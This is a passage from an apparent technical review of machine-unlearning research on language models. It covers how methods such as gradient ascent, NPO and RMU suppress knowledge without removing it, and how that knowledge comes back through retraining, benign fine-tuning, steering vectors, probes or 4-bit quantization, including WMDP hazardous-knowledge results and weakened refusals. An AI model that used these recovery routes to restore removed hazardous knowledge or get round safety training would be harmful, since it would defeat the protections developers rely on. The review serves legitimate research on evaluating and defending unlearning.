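Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because its effect grows as the model forgets. Each step changes the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Gradient ascent lowers p towards 0, so the changes get larger, whereas ordinary training raises p towards 1 and they shrink. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, call the usual result catastrophic collapse, because the model loses everything else as well.

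Gradient difference limits the damage by adding ordinary training on the retain set:

L = −L_forget + α · L_retain

The number α sets how strongly training protects the retain set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) addresses the stopping problem instead. It keeps only the half of the DPO loss that concerns the rejected answer, so the training pressure against that answer fades once the model is much less likely to give it than the original model was.

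Training on wrong answers uses ordinary gradient descent on false statements. Deeb and Roger's version turns every incorrect option of a multiple-choice question into a sentence for the model to learn. Even if a model learned them all perfectly, its answers would still reveal the correct option, because that would be the only one it never chose.

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, acts on activations. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) treats such methods as a separate family from those that train on text or on output probabilities. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, and training minimises

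‖h(x_forget) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(x_retain) − h₀(x_retain)‖²

Here h is the activation at that layer in the model being trained, h₀ is the activation in the original model, and c sets the length of the random target. The later layers receive something close to noise when the unwanted topic comes up, and their usual input on other text. The loss depends only on activations up to the chosen layer, so the later layers get no gradient and keep whatever they stored about the topic.

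### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: gradient difference, wrong-answer training and RMU. Each dataset had 785 multiple-choice questions in five groups of 157. They applied each method to all 785 facts, retrained the model on four groups (628 questions) and tested it on the fifth. They repeated the retraining with a different test group and averaged the results.

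Three of the datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, and biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. The team applied unlearning to the facts written as plain sentences but used multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so that a method could not succeed just by suppressing one format.

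The retraining can't reteach the tested facts because they are independent of the facts used for retraining. Learning that Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone work out when Pac-Man came out. Retraining can get the model to attempt answers again, but the answers to the 157 test questions have to come from information already in its weights. To keep the facts independent, Deeb and Roger cut 3,260 WMDP questions to 785, dropping near-duplicates and questions that tested a skill. They also sorted MMLU by subject, so the test questions came from different subjects than the retraining questions.

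They measured the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the 157 test questions. The original model gets the same retraining so that practice with the question format helps both models. The rate doesn't fall to zero when a model has lost everything, because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model scored 80%, pure guessing would give a recovery rate of 31%.

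For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method when the developer allowed unlearning to lower accuracy on other questions by at most 5%. If the original model scored 80%, the unlearned model would score at least 70% after retraining, which is a little over four fifths of the original model's lead over guessing.

The methods fell short even when they were allowed to damage other knowledge. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that the model's accuracy on questions it should still have been able to answer fell to 25%, but retraining still restored much of its accuracy on the years it was meant to forget. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in a model released by RMU's inventors. Another released model had gone through RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a wider search over learning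 rates and training lengths, retraining brought it to the same accuracy as the original model.

These results have no control model that was never trained on the facts, since nobody has such a version of Llama 3. They also depend on the facts being independent of each other, which is plausible for the years of unrelated events and slightly less so for exam questions.

Deeb and Roger also checked that retraining can recover facts known to be hidden. They froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the first half on invented birth years until the model got 98% right. Then they froze the first half and applied gradient difference to the second, using a retain set of other birth years from the same dataset. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birth years targeted for unlearning and stayed at 82% on the others. The first half must still have held what it had learned, and retraining quickly brought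 accuracy on the targeted birth years back to 83%.

### Invented birthdays that did not come back

The results were different for the fourth dataset, a set of random names with random birth years that the team first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference or wrong-answer training, but still high after RMU.

An early draft of the study reported that these birthdays came back too. A reviewer then asked about duplicate names, and Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birth years. After they corrected the dataset, most of the recovery disappeared.

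The original model presumably knew nearly all the birthdays, so a rate below 35% is close to that of the never-trained control, which reached about 31% accuracy. The same kind of retraining had recovered birth years hidden behind frozen layers, so gradient difference and wrong-answer training may have removed most of this information.

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse, which fits the thin wrappers Jain and colleagues found. The type of fact could also explain the difference. A real event appears in many documents, in different words and alongside related facts, while a random birthday has no such connections. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by mixing invented facts into the pretraining data, as Zheng and colleagues did with their biographies, and then unlearning them.

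This matters because many unlearning studies use TOFU, which has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget a few. To get a control model that never saw those few, they only need another fine-tuning run without them. But a method that succeeds on TOFU may still fail on knowledge from pretraining. If invented facts are easier to remove, a failure on TOFU is more informative than a success. So far, the evidence that invented facts are easier to remove comes mainly from one dataset.

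### Changed retrieval

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of the network that produces the apparent forgetting. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B to unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using DPO or gradient difference on texts from the models' pretraining data or an open replica of it. They then restored parts of the original model in the unlearned one, five layers at a time.

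In separate experiments, they restored the MLP neurons' value vectors, the activations that set how strongly each neuron adds its vector, and the outputs of the attention layers. They scored each one as

recovery score = 1 − E_restored / E_unlearned

where E is the average squared difference from the original model's token scores over the next 30 tokens of its answers. A score of 1 means that the original answers came back completely.

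Restoring the value vectors gave a score below 0.001 at every layer. Restoring attention outputs gave more than 0.3 in the middle layers and more than 0.4 in the late ones. Restoring the neurons' activations in just the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more, and restoring activations and attention together gave more than 0.9. Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning changed how the models retrieve knowledge but did not change the knowledge stored in them.

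The result for the value vectors is more informative, because restoring them should have helped if unlearning had worked by overwriting them. The high scores are less surprising, since activations copied from the original model's last layers can carry its answer. The study also made comparisons only with the original model, not with one that had never learned the concepts. It is good evidence about how these methods work, but the retraining results are better evidence that the knowledge survived.

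Changing retrieval also had side effects. As training went on, the answers to unrelated questions changed along with the answers about the target concepts.

### Forgetting a skill with random labels

A developer can try to remove a skill by training the model on random answers. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried this with Llama 2 7B on a range of tasks, each reduced to a choice between two options. They first fine-tuned the model on correct answers, then on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. If the skill were gone, the model would get about 50% of new questions right.

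The table gives its accuracy on new questions for some of the tasks. The goal in entailment tasks is to determine whether one sentence follows from another or, in QNLI, whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

| Task | Type of question | After 100 random-label examples | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy | school science | 84% | 86% |
| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 66% | 50% |
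| PIQA | physical common sense | 71% | 69% |
| SciQ | science | 84% | 76% |
| RTE | entailment | 57% | 50% |
| QNLI | entailment | 71% | 50% |
| MultiNLI | entailment | 61% | 79% |

Zhang and colleagues report that forgetting spread to new questions in tasks like entailment, but affected only the training questions in science and common-sense tasks. Both groups have exceptions, including MultiNLI and ARC Challenge. The team stopped training as soon as accuracy on the test questions fell below 50%, so some of the 50% scores may be brief low points.

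The model forgot more on tasks where it had been less confident in its answers and where its activations had varied less from question to question, though both links were weak. Task difficulty didn't predict forgetting. The damage also didn't follow the content of the training data. Training on random answers to science questions left the model able to answer other science questions but ruined its performance on entailment.

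Even where forgetting did spread, a linear probe on the model's activations could still separate right answers from wrong ones about as well as before. But the study did not test the probe on a model that lacked the skill, so the probe may have learned some of the skill itself. The model could still answer new science questions without a probe, which is stronger evidence that the knowledge remained.

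### How harmless data brings answers back

Unlearned content can return after fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it. Results on the BLUR benchmark had suggested that more returns when the new data is closer in topic to what was unlearned. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, noticed that BLUR's datasets differed in size, so the model trained for more steps on some than on others. They gave every dataset the same number of steps and took the best score from each run. Training on "Lorem ipsum"-style filler then restored a model's answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as training on Harry Potter passages did. The score measures word overlap with the original model's answers, so part of the rise may only mean that the model had started to write normal sentences again.

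Their main experiment has a stricter measure and a never-trained control. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned TOFU's 200 authors and made it unlearn ten of them. The test asked for the full names of those authors given details such as a birthplace and a date of birth, and an answer counted only if it contained the exact name. They then fine-tuned the model in two ways:

- on other questions about the same authors, such as their genres or awards
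- on questions that asked for full names in the same wording, but about different authors

Training on questions with the same wording brought back far more names than training on questions about the same authors, even though the questions about the same authors often contained the names the model was supposed to have forgotten. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the same-author questions recovered nothing, while the same-wording questions recovered names within a few updates. A control model that had never learned the ten authors scored 0% throughout with both datasets, so the names must have been in the unlearned model's weights. These were invented facts, which Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays might have suggested were easy to remove.

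Yoon, Hong and colleagues think the cause is the repetitive wording of the forget set. Most answers start with some version of "The full name of the author is", so gradient ascent can raise the loss by making that phrase unlikely without doing much to the name. They compared the average loss on the two kinds of token:

loss ratio = L_template / L_keyword

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the model was losing the phrase faster than the name. Fine-tuning on other authors then restored the phrase, and the name followed. Safety training has a similar weakness when it changes only the first few words of an answer. When the team used DPO and other safety-training methods for unlearning, this kind of fine-tuning undid the unlearning even more easily.

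They then had GPT-4o rephrase the forget set in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio moved towards 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning no names came back. The model also kept more of its other knowledge. This may be closer to removal, but the test used fine-tuning data in the original wording. A fairer test would use data about other authors with wording as varied as the new forget set.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* shows a similar recovery in networks small enough to read directly. Each two-layer network learned a logical formula such as "(A and B and C and D) or (E and F and G and H)". Each bracketed group is one concept, and the first layer's weights show which concepts the network recognises. The researchers applied unlearning to one concept until the network no longer recognised it, then fine-tuned the network on the other concepts for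 up to 60 passes over the data.

After gradient ascent, 46% of the networks again recognised at least 80% of examples of the removed concept. The figure was 83% after task-vector unlearning, which trains a copy of the network to be better at the unwanted concept, then subtracts the resulting weight change from the original. Both methods had barely changed the direction of the weights, and fine-tuning moved the networks almost entirely along the line between the unlearned and original networks. For task vectors, movement along this line made up 94% to 100% of the average movement. Random movement would average only about 42% for a concept with four weights.

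The third method, distillation, trained a new network to imitate the old one on data without the unwanted concept. These networks serve as a rough control for networks never trained on the concept. None of them recovered it from unrelated data, which shows that such data doesn't teach it. But they also failed to learn it in 60 passes over a mixture that did contain it, so they may simply have been harder to train.

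### Comparing activations with a never-trained model

Lee, Kim and Jo use a never-trained model to measure how much knowledge an unlearned model's activations still contain. They start with a full model that knows the forget set and a control that trained only on the retain set. They run both on the same question and copy the control's activations at one layer into the full model. The log-probability of the right answer falls by some amount Δ₁, which shows how much of the knowledge the full model carries at that layer. Copying from the unlearned model instead gives a fall of Δ₂. The score for one fact is

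Σ Δ₁ · min(max(Δ₂/Δ₁, 0), 1) / Σ Δ₁

summed over the layers where Δ₁ is large enough to matter. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's activations are no more use than the control's, and 0 means that the knowledge is intact.

On a model with a billion parameters, the score rose with the share of the forget set left out of training. Models trained without 10%, 50% and 100% of the set scored 0.153, 0.496 and 1.000. The team also compared 30 models that had seen the forget set with 30 that had not. Given one model of each kind, the score would rank them correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the best measure based on output. Its larger advantage was stability when the team compressed or briefly retrained models. Across 150 models unlearned with eight methods, its changes were less misleading than those of most other measures.

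A high score still does not prove removal. RMU fills activations with something like noise, and copying noise into the full model would also ruin its answer. Because the formula caps each layer at 1, activations that lack a fact and activations that disrupt the model can score the same. Computing the score also requires a model that was never trained on the fact, which is easy to make for TOFU and nearly impossible for a fact from pretraining.

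### Steering vectors and hidden states

Two other 2026 studies recovered unlearned facts from activations, but neither compared its results with a model never trained on those facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on data about its 200 invented authors in one language, then trained them to forget two of those authors. Their main method was DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer.

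Unlearning in one language sometimes lowered scores in another. Before unlearning, a Qwen model that had learned about the authors in Turkish scored 99 out of 100 on Turkish questions about the authors to be forgotten and 11 on English ones. Unlearning in English still cut the Turkish score by 55 points. Activations for the same question in different languages were similar in the early and middle layers, and unlearning mostly changed the later layers, where the model turns its internal state into words.

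To reverse the effect, Xiang and colleagues took the fine-tuned model and made a copy of it forget some other authors. The difference between the two models' activations gave a direction g at each layer, which should represent forgetting in general. They then ran the original unlearned model and moved its activations h the other way at three neighbouring layers:

h ← h − α‖h‖ g

This recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Directions taken from English questions also worked for the other languages, though less well for some. Random directions of the same size recovered much less.

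The direction came from data about different authors, so it can't have contained the forgotten facts. The team chose the strength α and the number of layers by testing on the forgotten questions, and they describe the results as an upper bound. But these two settings hold far too little information to encode dozens of answers. The facts were probably still in the weights, even though the models had learned them by fine-tuning. Gradient ascent and NPO gave similar results. The method has limited use as an attack because it needs the model from before unlearning.

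Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how a model's output can hide what its activations contain. The last step in a language model multiplies the final activations by a matrix W to give every token a score. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities. If moving the activations in some direction v has just this effect, anything the model encodes along v is invisible in its output. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that

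I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

where S is the sensitive content, Z is the next token and C is the text so far. The number ε measures how far v is from having no effect on the output, and μ_S is the average position along v for each possible content. At ε = 0 the output reveals nothing about S, however much the activations contain. The theorem shows that this can happen, not that any particular method causes it.

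To test for remaining knowledge, researchers trained a copy of the output matrix at each layer to produce the answers the model was supposed to forget. They trained these probes on 80% of the forget set and tested them on the rest. On TOFU, WMDP's biology questions and a set of news articles, the probes usually recovered more of the information than the models' own output revealed. RMU had seemed effective under linear probes that only chose between options, but it leaked much more when the probe could produce a full answer.

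This evidence is weaker than Deeb and Roger's because the training and test facts were not clearly independent. TOFU's forget set has 400 questions about only 20 authors, and the split appears to be by question, so a probe could learn information about an author from one question and use it on another. Running the same probes on a model that had never seen the forget set would show how much they can recover this way.

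Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose PARS, a method that trains the model to make such probes fail while the probes learn to extract the forgotten content at several layers. The table shows how closely models' continuations matched the news articles they had unlearned, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. The original model scored 56.3.

| Method | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
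|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 22.5 | 73.2 |
| SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 |
| SAM (NPO made more resistant to relearning) | 0.0 | 41.3 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 |

Two of the methods ended well above the original model, so the fine-tuning must have taught some of the text from scratch. Fine-tuning a control model that had never seen the articles would show how much. PARS may have removed more of the articles than the other methods, or it may only have made the model slower to relearn them.

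## How far must the weights move before content is gone?

Many unlearning methods change the weights only slightly, which may be why old content survives. If so, training that moved the weights far enough would erase that content. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in image classifiers in *From Dormant to Deleted* and found that the distance the weights moved helped predict whether forgotten content would come back. In language models, distance has predicted this less reliably.

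### A test with image classifiers

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a network with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small pictures in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of the 5,000 airplane pictures, picked because they looked unusual for their class. The team applied an unlearning method, fine-tuned the network for ten passes over the other 49,500 pictures, and then tested it on forgotten pictures.

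Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten pictures to around 50%, but fine-tuning on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%. These methods included SCRUB, training on random labels, and circuit breakers, which push a network's activations on the forget set away from their original values. A control network that had never seen the forgotten pictures stayed just below 50% after the same fine-tuning. The recovered answers therefore didn't come from the retain set and must have remained in the unlearned networks' weights.

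The test needed unusual pictures because the control classified typical airplanes almost perfectly without having been trained on them. A high score on typical airplanes would therefore not be evidence of memory.

Removal is easier to test here than in a language model, where a fact can appear in thousands of documents, the model can infer it from other facts, and the test result depends on how the tester words the question. The team knew exactly which pictures to remove, could measure the result as plain accuracy, and could train a control in about three hours on one graphics card. But a picture's label is much simpler than most of the information in a language model.

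Recovery was somewhat weaker when the team fine-tuned on new pictures instead of the retain set. The original network had been trained on the retain and forget sets together, so training on the retain set again may pull the weights back towards that earlier state. A simple privacy attack, which tries to tell whether a picture was in the training data, did not reveal the problem. On the SCRUB network it was right 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

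### Two measures of movement

Siddiqui and colleagues compared two ways of measuring how far unlearning had moved a network. L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, taken over all the weights at once:

‖θᵤ − θ₀‖ = √ Σ (θᵤ,ᵢ − θ₀,ᵢ)²

Here θ₀ holds the original weights, θᵤ holds the weights after unlearning, and the sum runs over every weight i.

Linear mode connectivity concerns what lies between the two networks. The team built a series of blended networks

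θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θᵤ

for values of t from 0 to 1 and tested each one. If the blends all work well, the two networks are linearly connected. If performance collapses partway, there is a barrier between them, which suggests that they do the task in different ways.

The results on both measures matched expectations. SCRUB, random labels and circuit breakers moved the weights only a short distance. There was no barrier between the original network and the SCRUB network, but there was one for the control and for the more resistant methods.

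L2 distance was the more reliable of the two. One method created a barrier by training the network to do badly at the halfway blend. Its barrier was larger than those of the other methods, but it moved the weights relatively little. On CIFAR-10, it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights further, though it did much better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

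### Fine-tuning, decay and noise

In these experiments, plain fine-tuning on the retain set did not make the network forget the airplanes at all, so further training does not necessarily wear old content away. Fine-tuning worked better with a weight decay of 0.001 or with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and so drives many of them to zero. Both resisted relearning better than methods that acted only on the network's outputs.

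Two other methods did best. One added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tuned on the retain set. Noise of that size moves 11 million weights a Euclidean distance of about 66 in total. The other fine-tuned on the retain set while rewarding distance from the old weights.

The table shows accuracy on the forgotten airplanes for decay and for noise, before and after the relearning test with the retain set.

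| Passes during unlearning | Decay, before | Decay, after | Noise, before | Noise, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Noise worked after one pass, while decay needed about 100, a third as many as the original training took. But both networks ended above the control, so they had probably kept a little information about the forgotten pictures.

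The result for decay doesn't carry over to language models. At the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ used here, the AdamW formula would shrink an unused weight by only about 0.04% in 100 passes, assuming the same batch size as in pretraining. But Siddiqui and colleagues report using Adam. If they used its usual L2 form of decay, an unused weight could move by as much as 0.2 to 0.4 over the run, enough to wipe out most weights in such a network.

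Resisting relearning also lowered accuracy. After 100 passes, the network scored 88.2% on ordinary test pictures with decay and 86.0% with noise, compared with 93.8% after one pass with decay, when it had forgotten nothing. Relearning restored part of the lost accuracy. The explicit push was also fragile, because the forgotten pictures came back when the team reused its settings on ResNet-34, a network with nearly twice as many weights.

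Under Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, adding random noise to the weights has a theoretical advantage over pushing them in a predictable way, because nobody can subtract the noise without knowing its values. Someone might be able to reverse a predictable push and recover the old weights.

### Recovery by rounding

Distance seems to matter in language models too, because some unlearning is so slight that rounding the weights undoes it. Developers often round weights to save memory, which is known as quantization. A simple version is

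Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where N is the number of bits per weight and the maximum is taken over a group of weights.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.1, and unlearning moves another weight from 0.0300 to 0.0302. With 4 bits, the rounding step is 0.0125, so both values round to 0.025 and the change disappears. With 8 bits, the step is about 0.0008, and the two values round to different numbers. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses this difference in step size to explain why 8-bit rounding often preserves unlearning and 4-bit rounding often doesn't.

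*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on news articles and the Harry Potter books, using versions of gradient ascent and NPO that also protect the model's other abilities. On average, the unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose before 4-bit rounding and 83% after. In one case on the Harry Potter data, retention rose from 13% to 89%.

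This is unusually direct evidence of suppression. Simple rounding uses nothing except the weights, so it can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter.

Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to small learning rates and to training that protects other knowledge, which both keep the new weights close to the old ones. Raising the learning rate reduced recovery but could damage the model. They therefore updated only the parts of the model most involved with the forget set. This helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

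Rounding the weights did not bring back forgotten pictures in the image classifiers. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models are more vulnerable because they have far more weights, so unlearning needs to change each one less. But the comparison is limited because the image classifiers stopped working at about 8 bits, so the team could not test them at the coarser 4-bit rounding that restores knowledge in language models.

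Surviving rounding doesn't prove removal either. *KUDA* (2026) presents an unlearning method whose effect largely survived 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. That shows the change was too large for rounding to cancel, but the old knowledge could still be elsewhere in the weights.

### Distance as a predictor in language models

Some language-model results fit the distance explanation. REPO, a method for reducing toxic output, moved the weights much further than DPO or NPO and resisted relearning better, according to *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026).

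Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, with less favourable results, in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They then measured extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest exactly. A model that needs the first 60% scores 0.4. The table shows results for the one-billion-parameter model after it had unlearned a tenth of the authors. Relearning was one pass over the combined forget and retain sets.

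| Model | L2 distance from original | Extraction before relearning | Extraction after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 3.3 | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Gradient difference | 0.8 | 0.082 | 0.512 |
| NPO | 1.1 | 0.096 | 0.396 |
| RMU | 1.3 | 0.056 | 0.701 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.3 | 0.033 | 0.486 |
| Selective pruning | 120.1 | 0.131 | 0.275 |
| Forget-retain pruning | 111.3 | 0.062 | 0.121 |

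The relearning data included the forgotten answers, so some of the rise could be fresh learning. In the control, which measures this effect, one pass raised the score by only 0.01.

The control also shows that a model can be free of the content without its weights moving far. Its distance from the original was only 3.3 because both were fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model, and the content about the authors had been added to the original by fine-tuning. The two pruning methods, which set selected weights to zero, moved the weights more than 30 times as far, yet more of the content could still be recovered.

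Across 30 unlearned models, the rank correlation between how far the weights moved and how much content returned was −0.36. A correlation of −1 would mean that less content always returned in models whose weights had moved further. Excluding models unlearned with forget-retain pruning, the team's own method, the correlation was only −0.10. For the models with 3 billion parameters, it became slightly positive.

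Random noise also failed to remove the content. Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.004 to the MLP weights of Qwen2.5-14B, moving the model a distance of 404. Its accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, while its general knowledge score fell from 78.8% to 74.0%. RMU moved the same model a distance of only 26 and cut its cybersecurity accuracy to 47.9%. Stronger noise might have removed more, but it would also have done more general damage. Such damage was much easier to repair in the earlier experiment's classifiers because their retain set covered everything they were supposed to do.

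Mode connectivity was no more useful. Chen and colleagues found no barrier between the original model and 42 unlearned ones, including models that returned very different amounts of the content. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found that most unlearned models were not smoothly connected to a retrained model when connectivity was measured by forgetting. NPO was the exception on TOFU, yet NPO models returned much more of the content than the control in Chen and colleagues' experiments. So a smooth connection to a model without the content is not good evidence that the content is gone.

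Cheng and Amiri also tested models along the straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. For much of the way, the models behaved almost like the original, and strong forgetting appeared only past a certain point. Word-for-word recall usually fell before other knowledge of the same text did. A model just past the point where strong forgetting appears might need only a small move back toward the original weights to recover what it had lost.

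### Which weights and directions change

Chen and colleagues propose that an edit's resistance to fine-tuning depends on which weights it changes. As in a linear model, training can't change a weight whose input is zero on all the training data, so an edit will survive fine-tuning on the retain set if it affects weights that are active mostly on the forget set.

To measure this, they gave each weight a score for its importance to the forget set:

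Fᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · xⱼᶠ / (xⱼʳ + ε)

Here xⱼᶠ and xⱼʳ are the typical activations of input j on the forget and retain sets, and ε prevents division by zero. A matching score R swaps the two sets. If D holds the squared changes to the weights, the measure is

FRAG = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

where cos is cosine similarity, so the measure is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter to the forget set. Its rank correlation with recovery was −0.78, or −0.74 without the team's own method.

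FRAG predicts resistance much better than distance does, but an edit can resist an attack without removing the content, because the attacker's data doesn't affect the weights the edit changed. After ten passes over the forget and retain sets, extraction strength rose to 0.752 for the model edited with forget-retain pruning and 0.820 for the one edited with NPO, while the control reached 0.365. The pruned model had kept something that made relearning easier, even though pruning had cut its general usefulness score from about 0.59 to 0.41.

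Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied directions in a model's activations instead of individual weights. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on the forget set and ranked the directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few directions accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along them. The minor components changed less but recovered less. A simplified analysis explains the pattern. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that relearning has reversed along direction k is about

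1 − exp(−c σₖ² T)

where σₖ is the spread of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. A direction with a tenth of the spread takes 100 times as many steps to recover by the same amount.

Xiao and colleagues then removed the dominant directions from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that training had to act on the minor components. They tested this with RMU and with MLP breaking, which trains the outputs of MLP blocks to be at right angles to their original values. They also combined their method with CIR, an existing method that removes dominant directions from the gradients. The table shows accuracy on cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6% and guessing would give 25%. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they retrained the models on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest.

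| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% |

Targeting minor components did little by itself. Combined with CIR and MLP breaking, it left the model's accuracy not far above chance after retraining, while its general-knowledge score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%. For knowledge from pretraining, this is much better than what Deeb and Roger achieved with the methods they tested.

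This may still be slow recovery rather than removal. The formula predicts that the minor components will also return if relearning lasts long enough. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the gradients along these components tend to cancel out, so an attacker could not reliably restore them. A much longer retraining run, or an attack aimed at the minor components, would test whether they return.

### Mixing in random weights

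Another 2026 method combines noise with a strong form of decay. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, replace a small part of every weight with a fresh random value at each step:

θₜ = α θₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) θ_random − η gᵣ + c η g_f

Here gᵣ and g_f are the gradients on the retain and forget sets, and c sets the strength of gradient ascent on the forget set. Without the gradients, the share of the original weights left after t steps is αᵗ. With α = 0.99, 500 steps would leave less than 1%. Meanwhile, training on the retain set rebuilds whatever the model needs to perform well on that set.

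Combining weight decay with noise is, in principle, a good way to remove information, because decay shrinks what is left of the old weights and noise hides it. In image classifiers, this method produced networks closer to a retrained one than older methods did, and those networks were generally slow to relearn the forgotten pictures.

In Stable Diffusion, an image generator, adding the random weights to an existing method called ESD cut the share of nude images from 41.3% to 22.4%, but the model then relearned slightly faster. Tran and Woo measured delay by adding up the remaining error at every relearning step, and this total fell from 538 to 524. They suggest that the optimiser, Adam, may partly explain the faster relearning, since their theory assumes plain gradient descent. They did not test language models, so their results give no direct evidence about erasing text or facts.

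### Forgetting without a relearning test

Ordinary fine-tuning also makes language models forget, and the amount follows fairly regular laws. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA adapters of several sizes, using either instructions and answers or recent news articles. Forgetting meant how poorly the fine-tuned model predicted the original model's own next-token choices on Wikipedia text. It closely followed a straight line:

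L_forget = s − c · L_new

where L_new is the loss on the fine-tuning data, and s and c are constants for each dataset. For the instruction data, c was about 1.73, so each drop of 0.1 in the new loss came with a rise of about 0.17 in forgetting. Forgetting also grew as a power law, shifted by a constant, in the number of trained parameters and the number of steps. Stopping early or using a smaller adapter reduced forgetting only by making the model learn less.

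This measure detects changes that an accuracy score misses. After 200 steps on the instruction data, accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the model kept its original answer on just 67.2% of them. Fine-tuning also weakened the model's safety training. The model refused 32 of 50 harmful requests before fine-tuning, 24 after training on news, and 16 after training on instructions.

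These numbers measure changes in output, and Kalajdzievski reports no relearning test to show whether any information was lost. Removing the LoRA adapter would undo all the measured forgetting. The laws therefore help predict how much a model's behaviour will change, but not how much information fine-tuning has erased.

Some newer studies tested relearning. Zheng and colleagues found that most of the apparent forgetting was suppression. Luo and colleagues saw signs of real loss in a small model that had stopped writing French. Bordt and colleagues measured forgetting during long pretraining but did not test relearning.

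### Why a large distance is not proof

A network's weights can move a long way without the network losing any information. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, the output stays exactly the same. Repeating such swaps throughout the network could move the weights a very large L2 distance without removing any information. Real training doesn't swap neurons this neatly, but the example shows that no fixed distance guarantees removal.

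A small distance is more informative, as a sign that the content may return. In all six of Chen and colleagues' comparisons on TOFU, which covered two model sizes and three forget-set sizes, the four gradient-based methods ended up closer to the original than the never-trained control did. After relearning on both sets, all four recovered far more of the content than the control. Developers therefore have good reason to expect the content to return if unlearning has barely moved the weights, but they still need a relearning test if the weights have moved a long way.

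## Can content be kept out by filtering data or training a fresh network?

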